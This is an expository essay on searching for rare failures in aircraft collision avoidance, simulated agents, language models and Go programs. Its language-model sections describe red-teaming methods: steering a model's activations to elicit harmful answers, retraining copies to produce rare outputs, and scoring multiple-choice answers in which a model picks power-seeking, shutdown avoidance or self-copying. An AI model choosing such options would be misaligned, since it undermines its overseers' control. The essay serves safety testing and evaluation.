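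A limit on how far back an agent's memory reaches is more promising. Suppose the delivery robot remembers only the layout of the last room it crossed, and engineers have confirmed this by reading its program. Its behaviour in a room then depends only on that room and the one before. If the robot is otherwise deterministic, the tester can reset it, run it through two layouts in a row, and repeat this for all 100 million ordered pairs. If it never collides in these tests, it will not collide in any sequence of these layouts, however long. If it remembers the last two rooms, the tester needs to run a trillion sequences of three layouts.

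## Aircraft collision avoidance: stress testing and exhaustive analysis

ACAS X is a family of systems that track nearby aircraft and advise a pilot or a drone how to avoid a collision. ACAS Xa, for crewed aircraft, gives vertical advice, such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. ACAS Xu, for drones, can also advise turns. An early neural-network version of ACAS Xu stored only its last advisory, just as the delivery robot stores only the last room. A few numbers can also describe two aircraft and how they are moving. Together, these facts make exhaustive analysis conceivable, and researchers have tried both that and adversarial search.

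The failure here is a near mid-air collision, or near collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports that ACAS Xa made near collisions 17% to 54% less likely than TCAS, the system it was designed to replace, in three sets of simulated encounters. In the largest set, of 75 million encounters, about 3.6 in 10,000 still ended in a near collision. Some risk remains because pilots take time to respond, sensors are noisy and designers have to limit the number of alarms.

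### An adversary that flies both aircraft

Lee and colleagues searched for the remaining failures in prototypes of ACAS Xa. In their simulator, an adversary decides how the pilots change speed, turn, climb and descend. After a pilot receives a first advisory, the adversary keeps full control for five seconds. The pilot then follows the vertical advice exactly, and the adversary controls only turns and speed. The sensors have no noise for the adversary to exploit.

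A completely free adversary could almost always cause a near collision by making one aircraft swerve at the last moment, which would teach the designers little. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for the most likely failures. They used a statistical model of how aircraft fly, learned from US radar data, which gives a probability density p(x | s) for each manoeuvre x in each situation s. The adversary's reward has three parts:

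- log p(x | s) at every step
- a fixed bonus if the encounter ends in a near collision
- a penalty equal to the distance at closest approach if it doesn't

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among encounters that end in a near collision, the most likely one gets the highest reward. The penalty steers the search towards close calls before it has found any failure.

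The US aviation authority supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, and the researchers could not read or save its internal state. Their adversary therefore picks a seed for the random-number generator at each step, and the generator draws the manoeuvre. The same seeds reproduce the same encounter, so the search can return to any moment by restarting the simulation and replaying the seeds up to that point. The search uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of seed sequences and spends most of its runs on the branches with the highest rewards so far, while occasionally trying others.

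The adversary produced 18 near collisions from 100 starting situations with two aircraft, using 2,000 search iterations for each. With three aircraft, it produced 25 from 100 starting situations. Random simulation with the same computing time produced none in the two-aircraft encounters.

In some of the 18, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one and climbed towards the other. The three-aircraft search found a flaw in coordination. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, telling one to climb and the other to descend, and an aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others move around it. In rare encounters, all three received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of this problem, which also occurs in TCAS.

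Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators on the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and rewarded the adversary for a near collision in one but not the other. They kept the ten best encounters from each of 2,700 starting situations. Of these 27,000 encounters, 28 ended in a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When they swapped the two systems, they found 39 encounters that ended in a near collision with TCAS but not with ACAS X.

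The starting situations were dangerous and the adversary chose the manoeuvres, so the 18% is not a failure rate for normal flying. In the other 82 situations, the search found no near collision, but Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

### From where can the other aircraft force a collision?

To be certain that a situation is safe, an analyst has to consider everything the other aircraft could do. The analyst can do this with Isaacs's differential games, treating the other aircraft as the pursuer and their own as the evader, and working out which one wins from each starting state. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, call the set of states from which the pursuer can force a collision within a given time the *backward reachable tube*.

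Let x be the state, which for two aircraft at the same altitude can be their relative position and heading. Let g(x) be the safety margin, such as the distance between them minus 500 feet, so that a near collision means g(x) ≤ 0. Let V(τ, x) be the smallest margin over the next τ seconds if the evader steers to keep it large and the pursuer steers to make it small. The backward reachable tube is the set of states with V(τ, x) ≤ 0.

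The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation describes how V changes as the time allowed increases:

∂V/∂τ = H(x, ∇V), where H(x, ∇V) = max_a min_b [∇V · f(x, a, b)] and V(0, x) = g(x).

Here a is the evader's steering, b is the pursuer's, and f(x, a, b) is the resulting rate of change of the state. ∇V is the gradient of V with respect to the state, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the aircraft move. The evader chooses a to maximize this rate, and the pursuer, who can respond to that choice instantly, chooses b to minimize it.

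On its own, this equation gives the margin at the end of the τ seconds. To include collisions along the way, V must also never exceed the present margin. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, write the two conditions together as

max{∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V), V − g(x)} = 0.

Suppose a drone flees along a straight line at up to 500 feet per second from a pursuer that can fly at 600. The state is the gap x in feet, and g(x) = x − 500. A longer gap is better for the drone, foot for foot, so H = 500 − 600 = −100 and

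V(τ, x) = x − 500 − 100τ.

The pursuer can force a near collision within 60 seconds from any gap up to 6,500 feet. If the drone is instead faster by the same amount, H is +100. V then stays at its upper limit, x − 500, and the pursuer wins only if the aircraft are already too close.

This calculation assumes the evader steers as well as possible. It shows whether a collision is avoidable, but not whether ACAS X would avoid it. To check a particular controller, the analyst replaces the maximum over a with the advice the controller gives.

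### The cost of a grid

Few games have a solution that can be written as a short formula. For the rest, the standard method computes V at every point of a grid. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as does the number of tests needed to cover a continuous space. Givens and colleagues use 81 values for each of the three variables in a two-aircraft game, or 531,441 points. At the same resolution, six variables need about 2.8 × 10^11 points and nine need 1.5 × 10^17. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five variables.

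A neural network can approximate V without a grid. *ConDR* trains one to favor underestimates of V, because an overestimate can make a dangerous state look safe. In the three-variable game, where the grid gives the true value, the network's estimate was at or below that value in 96% of states, compared with 66% for an earlier method.

With nine or thirteen variables, no true answer is available for comparison. Givens and colleagues instead sampled 200,000 points and calculated an error bound that holds, with 99.9% confidence, for 99% of the sampled distribution. They acknowledge that this is not a formal certificate, since a dangerous region could lie in the other 1%. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) also states that neural approximations of this kind generally have no guarantee of correctness.

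### A correct network can still cause a collision

The designers of ACAS X also used dynamic programming on a grid to calculate a table that lists the advice for each situation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizontal table for ACAS Xu exceeds 2 gigabytes even after heavy thinning, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore compressed a prototype of the table into 45 small neural networks of 300 neurons each, one for each combination of the last advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network selects one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn.

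*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that can check a requirement on such a network for every input in a continuous range. Each neuron calculates a number z and outputs max(0, z), so it either outputs zero or passes z on unchanged. If the analyst knew which case applied to each neuron, the network would reduce to linear formulas, which the simplex algorithm can handle. But 300 neurons have 2^300 combinations of cases. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains how the program avoids trying them all. The program temporarily allows neurons' outputs to differ from max(0, z), repairs these mismatches one by one, and considers a neuron's two cases separately only when it has to.

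One requirement was for the network to command a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes 186 checks of these networks, each with a time limit of 116 seconds.

This kind of check, called open-loop verification, covers a single decision. It doesn't show that the turn comes early enough, or that the next advisory won't undo it. Ruling out collisions requires closed-loop verification, which analyzes the aircraft and the controller together through the whole encounter.

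### Tracing every collision back to its start

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted this for the 45 networks over their full range of speeds. They started from the collisions and worked backwards. With the intruder fixed at one point and flying east, they divided all possible near collisions into cells:

| Quantity | Number of cells |
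|---|---|
| Drone's position | 4 |
| Drone's speed | 11 |
| Intruder's speed | 12 |
| Drone's heading | 240 |
| Last advisory | 5 |
| Vertical separation (zero throughout, or closing) | 2 |

Multiplying these gives 1,267,200 cells. For each cell, the program calculates where the two aircraft could have been a second earlier, given the last advisory. It then runs the networks on those earlier states, keeps the states in which the networks would have given that advisory, and goes back another second. If no states are left, no encounter can end in that cell. If the program gets back to a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found an encounter that starts normally and ends in a near collision.

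The earlier states form a continuous range, so no program can run the networks on every one. Bak and Tran therefore round the positions, speeds and headings before the networks receive them. States that round to the same values form a cell, and one run covers the whole cell. For the rounded controller, the search meets the standard of guaranteed capture, because every near collision belongs to some cell and the program traces every cell. A near collision found this way may not occur with the original controller, so Bak and Tran replay it without rounding and, if the aircraft miss each other, repeat the analysis with finer cells.

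The program usually needed less than a minute to find near collisions that also happened without rounding. In one, the drone flies at 114 feet per second and a much faster intruder approaches from behind. The drone is already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks' advice turns it back, and the two pass within 254 feet. Without the advice, there would have been no near collision. In another, the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second. The advice switches from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision, just as the intruder's measured angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The two angles are the same direction but very different inputs to the networks.

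Many of the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the drone's speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. After 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases, they proved that the rounded controller is safe in that range. The proof failed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found a near collision under the original controller at 964.

### What 150 million simulations missed

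Bak and Tran compared their method with random simulation under the same ideal conditions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each, the number an earlier study used to evaluate the networks. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and the vertical gap was closing, the average was 0.07 per batch. By the formula for random testing, about 93% of such batches would contain no near collisions.

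The simulations also found only part of the failure region. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two aircraft's speeds, but its figures show that the intruder was fast and the drone slow.)

| | Simulation | Backward tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest drone in a near collision, same altitude | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Fastest drone in a near collision, closing vertically | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |
| Slowest intruder in a near collision, same altitude | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |

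An engineer who saw only the simulations might have concluded that a drone flying at 500 feet per second was safe. Importance sampling, which draws more of the tests from dangerous conditions, might have narrowed the gap, but Bak and Tran did not try it.

### What the proof assumes

The proof for fast drones holds only under these conditions:

- **Dynamics:** Both aircraft keep a constant speed. The drone turns at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, and the intruder flies straight.
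- **Sensors:** The controller receives exact measurements, which it then rounds.
- **Pilots:** The drone follows each advisory exactly and at once.
- **Time:** A near collision counts only if it exists at one of the moments, a second apart, when the controller acts.

Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so a near collision could begin and end between two checks. Bak and Tran note that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

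Ideal assumptions make a counterexample more convincing and a proof less so. If the drone gets too close even with perfect sensors and an instant response to commands, the controller is at fault. But a proof that assumes an instant response doesn't cover a pilot who needs five seconds to respond, and some of the near collisions Lee and colleagues found arose during that delay. The two studies tested different members of the family, so their results don't show which method would have found more failures in the same system.

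Dropping the assumption that the intruder flies straight would be harder. In the straight-line chase, a faster pursuer catches the drone from any distance given enough time, and Bak and Tran note that ACAS Xu can't keep an aircraft safe from a faster intruder that tries to hit it. Any certificate therefore has to assume limits on what the intruder does, and those limits have to come from knowledge of real air traffic.

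A 2019 method by Julian and Kochenderfer can handle sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay, but it took 227 processor-hours to analyse a simpler system at one fixed pair of speeds. Under their ideal assumptions, Bak and Tran analysed the larger networks at those speeds in about two processor-hours (61 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors).

### Closed-loop verification in 2025 and 2026

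Most current tools work forwards from all permitted starting states, calculating for each later step a region that is certain to contain every state the system could reach. If none of these regions contains an unsafe state, the system is safe. The regions are usually larger than necessary, though, and the excess can build up from step to step until the result is inconclusive.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) present CLIPPER, a tool that reduces this excess by splitting the problem into smaller cases. It can split the range of a neuron or of the system's state at any step of a run. They tested it on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, with the systems simplified to move in discrete time steps. CLIPPER proved the requirement in six of the eight problems where it holds, and calculated the reachable regions in the other four, where it doesn't hold. The best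 competing tool, CORA, solved eight of the 12.

CLIPPER proved requirements for systems with up to six state variables. No tool in the comparison solved a quadrotor problem with 12 variables over 50 steps, or a spacecraft docking problem with only four variables over 40 steps. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that the best solvers still can't handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.

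The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) brings techniques from several disciplines into one framework for checking safety-critical systems. An earlier talk at JuliaCon (2025), a programming conference, applied some of the book's algorithms to stress testing two-aircraft collision avoidance.

Christensen and colleagues' Safety Net checks a compressed ACAS X network without analysing its internals. It runs the network on every entry in the original table and stores the correct advice wherever the network gets it wrong. The networks reproduce at least 97% of the entries. For a simplified horizontal system, the network and its stored corrections are together almost a thousand times smaller than the table, yet give the same advice at every grid point.

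An earlier version of the Safety Net verified agreement over continuous boxes of states, but the new one checks only the grid points. The network could still differ from the lookup table between those points, just as the delivery robot could crash between tested table positions. Since the lookup table defines correct advice, the Safety Net also reproduces any mistakes in it.

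## Simulated driving and walking agents: search guided by earlier failures

The adversary that steered aircraft into near collisions could learn from every run, because its reward included how close the aircraft had come. If runs are scored only as pass or fail, and the agent fails once in 100,000 runs, a search learns almost nothing until it happens to find a failure. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, addressed this problem by learning from the failures an agent had made while it was still in training.

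### Learning from an agent's early mistakes

A failure was a crash for the racing driver and a fall for the humanoid. Fully trained agents of either kind rarely fail, but the many half-trained versions produced during training fail often. Every training episode leaves a record of the setting, the stage of training and whether the agent failed. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure. Let g(x) be its prediction for the finished agent in setting x. To look for a failure, the tester draws a batch of settings from normal use, calculates g for each, and runs the agent only in the setting with the highest prediction. If the agent passes, the tester draws a new batch. Calculating g takes much less computation than simulating a run, so the tester can discard many unpromising settings with the computation needed for one test.

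The table gives the median number of runs before the first failure:

| Agent | Random testing | Guided by the predictor | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 200 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | about 3,300 times |

For comparison, the humanoid agent's whole training took only 300,000 episodes. In a later account by the DeepMind team, *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) report a reduction from days to minutes.

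The same account describes a companion experiment with agents that had to find a goal in a 3D maze. The agents did as well as humans on average, but an adversary that designed the mazes found surprisingly simple ones in which the agents never reached the goal. Random sampling almost never produced such mazes. The agents still usually failed with many of the walls removed, so the failures did not depend on one exact layout.

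### Measuring how often the agent fails

Five runs that end in a crash show that the agent can crash, but not how often it crashes in normal use, because the tester picked the tracks most likely to cause a crash. To estimate the failure rate in normal use, the tester has to correct for that choice.

Let P(x) be the probability that setting x comes up in normal use, and Q(x) the probability that the tester picks it. As before, f(x) is the true chance of failure in setting x, so the failure rate in normal use is p = Σ P(x) f(x). (For continuous settings, the sum becomes an integral.) The tester draws n settings x₁ to xₙ from Q, runs the agent in each, and records cᵢ = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

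p̂ = (1/n) Σ cᵢ P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

A failure in a setting that the tester picks 100 times as often as it occurs in normal use therefore counts for one hundredth. Statisticians call this method importance sampling. The average contribution of a run is

Σ Q(x) f(x) P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x) f(x) = p,

so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many campaigns. The cancellation works only where Q(x) is above zero. The condition is therefore that the tester must have some chance of picking every setting that occurs in normal use and can make the agent fail.

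Among all the choices of Q that meet this condition, the best is the one whose estimates vary least. Since cᵢ is either 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and the variance of one run's contribution is

Σ P(x)² f(x)/Q(x) − p².

Only the first term depends on Q. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives it a lower limit:

(Σ P(x)√f(x))² ≤ (Σ P(x)² f(x)/Q(x)) × (Σ Q(x)).

The last factor is 1 because Q is a probability distribution. The two sides are equal when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x), so this Q is the best choice.

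The square root matters when failures are intermittent. Suppose all layouts are equally common, and the delivery robot always crashes in one layout and crashes 1% of the time in each of 100 others. The single layout and the group of 100 then cause equally many crashes in normal use. Since √0.01 = 0.1, the rule gives each layout in the group a tenth as many tests as the single layout. The group therefore gets ten times as many tests in total, which it needs because its results are noisier.

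The tester doesn't know f, so Uesato and colleagues use the prediction g instead. A poor predictor makes the estimate more variable, but the estimate stays unbiased as long as g is above zero wherever f is.

### A crash that earlier versions never had

An unbiased estimate is little help to a tester who can run only one campaign. Suppose early versions of the delivery robot crashed in narrow gaps between the table and the chair. A predictor trained on those crashes gives g = 1 for each of the 100 layouts with a narrow gap and g = 10^−8 for each of the other 9,900, where no crashes were recorded. The finished robot crashes in only one of the 100 narrow-gap layouts. But it drives faster than any earlier version and skids into the chair in one wide-open layout, so its true failure rate is 2 in 10,000.

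The square roots of the two predictions are 1 and 0.0001, so the tester picks each narrow layout about once in 101 runs and the skid layout about once in a million. In a campaign of 1,000 runs, the tester will find the narrow-gap crash about ten times but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying the skid layout. In 999 campaigns out of 1,000, the estimate comes out near 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. In the remaining campaign, the skid counts as 101 crashes and raises the estimate to about 10%. The average estimate over all campaigns exactly equals the true rate.

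Suppose the engineers fix the narrow-gap crash and the tester repeats the campaign. Only the skid is left, and the tester has a 99.9% chance of reporting no failures. By Kaur's formula, that null result multiplies the odds that the skid exists by 0.999. Random testing has about a 10% chance of finding the skid in 1,000 runs and a 95% chance in 30,000, while the guided search needs about 3 million runs to reach 95%.

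The pure search for a first failure is even worse. With batches of 1,000 random layouts, the tester would run the skid layout only if the batch contained none of the 100 narrow ones, which happens in about four of every 100,000 batches.

The guided estimator was about 100 times as fast as random testing on the narrow-gap crash. The speed-up would have been the same on a robot that never skidded, because it depends only on failures that the search is good at finding. The humanoid result has the same limit. Finding a fall in 33 runs shows that some of the finished agent's falls resemble those of its weaker predecessors, but it doesn't show how many other falls don't. Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial testing often makes a system look more consistent with its requirements than it is.

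The spread of the results would not show the tester that something is missing. In the 999 unlucky campaigns, the ten or so crashes all have the same small weight, so the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.00003. The true standard error is 100 times larger, and nearly all of it comes from the skid that the tester never saw.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the problem is general. For any tolerance, there is a number of samples at which the estimated variance will probably fall below it, whatever the two distributions are. But an accurate estimate can require an arbitrarily large number of samples. The sample size in their proof is astronomical, so the theorem matters mainly as a point of principle, but they also show the variance check failing in a simple simulation with up to a million samples. They suggest watching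 how much of the total weight comes from the single heaviest sample. This check can fail too. In their example, about half of what the tester wants to measure is at one point out of N, and until the tester draws that point, all the weights are equal and the check shows no problem.

### Keeping some of the tests random

One precaution that adds little testing is to draw a fixed share ε of the tests from normal use, whatever the predictor outputs. This is called a defensive mixture. No failure can then count for more than 1/ε, or take more than 1/ε times as many runs to find as with random testing. If the robot's tester sets ε to 10%, the narrow-gap crash takes about 112 runs to find instead of 101, and the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of finding the skid falls from 3 million to about 275,000.

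Several groups have adopted this precaution. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses it to test language models on benchmarks they have nearly mastered, where the remaining errors are concentrated in certain kinds of question. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses it to test a controller for the four-legged robot Go2, which fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. Random testing would take about 2,800 runs to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce the 100 needed for a precise estimate.

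*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) calculates a high-confidence upper bound on the chance that a system fails from a given set of starting states. The method first explores the set to learn where failures are likely, then concentrates its tests there. It draws the tests from a mixture distribution, which keeps the importance weights bounded.

Such a bound concerns how often failures happen, and it can be weaker than the one from random testing, even though guided testing is much better at finding failures the predictor rates as likely. A tester who doesn't trust the predictor at all can safely assume only that each run finds a failure with probability at least εp. With ε = 10%, 1,000 clean runs then show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3%, while 1,000 clean random runs would show that it is below 0.3%.

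### Rare answers from language models

In the 2018 experiments, the tester chose the setting but could not control Z, the randomness in the agent and its surroundings. For a language model, Z is the random choice of each token. A tester with white-box access can calculate the probability of every choice, and so can also apply importance sampling to Z while holding the prompt fixed.

Because of this randomness, testing only one answer per request can miss many failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74%.

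To estimate the probability of such rare answers, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which made harmful answers more likely. They sampled from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The results matched those of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

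They also found that rewording a request can greatly change the risk. The estimated probability of a harmful answer to one request to the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10^−12, but for the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings it was 0.0015, about 300 million times higher. The first figure is too small to confirm by brute force, but the example suggests that a clean result on one prompt may reveal little about similar prompts.

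Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, reached much rarer events by retraining a copy of the model to produce them. The training rewards the copy for getting closer to the event and penalizes it for drifting too far from the original model. The training needs no examples of the event, but it needs a signal that shows whether the copy is getting closer. The researchers used artificial test events so that they could calculate the true probabilities independently. In the main experiment, the event was a particular token appearing somewhere in the output.

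One comparison used GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, writing 50 tokens at a time. For events with probabilities between 10^−8 and 10^−7, about 1,100 samples from the copy were enough to get within a factor of ten of the truth in 95% of attempts. Sampling from the original model would have taken about 92 million. Even including the time to train the copy, the method reduced computing time about 950-fold. For common events, training the copy takes more computing time than it saves. For example, "the", "was" and "and" appear in that order within ten tokens 2.6 times in 1,000, and for this event the method used about 59 times as much computing time as plain sampling.

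A new form of the skid problem arises here. If the training signal leaves out some of the ways an event can happen, the copy learns to produce the others and may make the neglected ones even rarer. Yang and colleagues state that they can't use the weights they observe to certify coverage of paths they haven't observed. In their tests, the signal closely matched the event because they knew the probability of the target token at every step. For a failure such as an agent deleting important data, they suggest a signal based on a necessary condition, such as issuing a delete command. This signal would also favour harmless deletions, which wastes samples but is much less dangerous than leaving out some of the harmful ones.

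There is no settled way to score such methods. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when plain sampling gives an estimate of zero, the true probability could be 10^−10 or 10^−20. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a scoring rule that can handle estimates of zero and accounts for the unequal safety consequences of guessing too high and too low.

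### Forecasting failures from near misses

A developer may test 1,000 prompts and expect 100,000 from users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the worst few of the 1,000 to estimate the risk of the worst prompt among the 100,000. They measure each prompt's probability of producing the bad behaviour, even if it is tiny, and look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts.

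Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, suggests that for many distributions −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold, where p is the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 for n = 100 and 1 in 1,000 for n = 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 5.18 and 3.89, so the forecast for p is about 0.6% for 10,000 prompts and 2% for 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten riskiest prompts in the test set.

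The experiment used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts, made from a test set of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, they were that close 72% of the time. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

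In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an AI assistant for a job such as sales or medical advice. Under each prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test set had made the bad option the more likely one, the average errors were 0.14 and 0.18. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

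Angell and colleagues combined this kind of forecast with their own risk estimates. They randomly split 7,725 reworded harmful requests, and the estimates from 30% of them predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70% well. But each original request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request in the 70% had rewordings of the same original in the 30%.

Forecasts of this kind assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the riskiest test prompts are a guide to the riskiest prompts in use. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 belongs to a separate type that always makes the model misbehave, while the risks of the rest follow the fitted curve. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including one of this type, but 100,000 users' prompts have an 86% chance. In the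 other 98% of test sets, the ten riskiest prompts contain no evidence of this type, however well the curve fits them.

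## Go programs and language models retrained after each attack

When testers find a failure, developers usually retrain the agent, so testers then search a different agent. Retraining may remove the failure, leave similar ones in place or create new ones elsewhere. The best-documented case is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Between 2022 and 2024, it went through several rounds of attack by researchers and retraining by its developer. Go suits such experiments because the rules determine exactly who won, and an adversary can only place stones or pass.

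### How a weak player beats KataGo

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. More search steps per move make it stronger, and 64 are enough for superhuman play.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary on games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. It soon won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

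Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched program and got an adversary with a different strategy. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. This *cyclic* adversary won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move and 72% with ten million, yet it loses to human amateurs. Training it took 2,223 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100 graphics processor), or 14% of their estimate for KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

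### Three defences and the attacks that followed

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the retrained program when the program used 32 search steps. After 1,155 more GPU-days of training, the adversary used a slightly different ring of stones to win 47% of games against the retrained program, even when the program used 4,096 steps.

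Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two more defences. One was nine rounds of training KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then training the adversary to beat the new KataGo. The other was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a type of neural network that can directly relate distant points on the board. KataGo's convolutional network works outwards from small neighbourhoods, which might have explained why it misjudged large rings.

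| Program attacked | Attack | Search steps | Adversary's wins | Attack's compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
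| After nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The compute for each attack includes the earlier adversaries it started from. The first figure is 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues put KataGo's own training higher. The last is so large because the transformer program had little training.)

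In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. The developer added positions from this attack and the latest cyclic attack to the training data in February 2024. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0%, measured over 200 games, and the cyclic adversary's had fallen from 65% to 3%. Training an adversary for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of what KataGo's training had used by then, produced the larger cyclic attack.

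The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 search steps. Over the nine rounds, training the adversary also took far more compute than training the defender (5,114 GPU-days versus 282).

### Did retraining move the failures?

In a cave, a cleared passage becomes contaminated again if the evader can return to it. To find out whether retraining does something similar, a tester has to keep every version of the agent and every attack. If an attack that had stopped working succeeds again, retraining has reopened an old failure. If a new attack also works on older versions, the failure was probably already there and earlier searches missed it. If the new attack works only on the newest version, retraining may have created the failure.

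Tseng and colleagues ran the adversaries from all nine rounds against all the defenders. With at least 16 search steps, each defender usually beat every earlier adversary, so old failures showed little sign of returning. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which still included games from all earlier rounds. Those games served much the same purpose as regression tests.

The results also suggest that most of the failures already existed in earlier versions. The ninth adversary beat the defenders from every round. The adversary trained against the May 2024 version won 35% of games against the December 2023 version with 65,536 search steps, compared with 27% for the adversary trained against the December 2023 version itself. The original cyclic adversary, trained against KataGo with the passing rule, was just as effective against KataGo without the rule, so the rule had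 not created the weakness.

The gift attack is harder to interpret because it worked only against recent versions. KataGo's developer then found that older versions misjudged the same positions. The flaw was probably old, but this adversary could steer only recent versions into it. A tester should therefore put the old agent directly into the failing situation, since an attack can fail even when the flaw is present. Failures may still change over longer periods of training. An adversary that beat the 2022 version of KataGo also beat one from about a quarter of the way through its training, but did poorly against an even earlier one.

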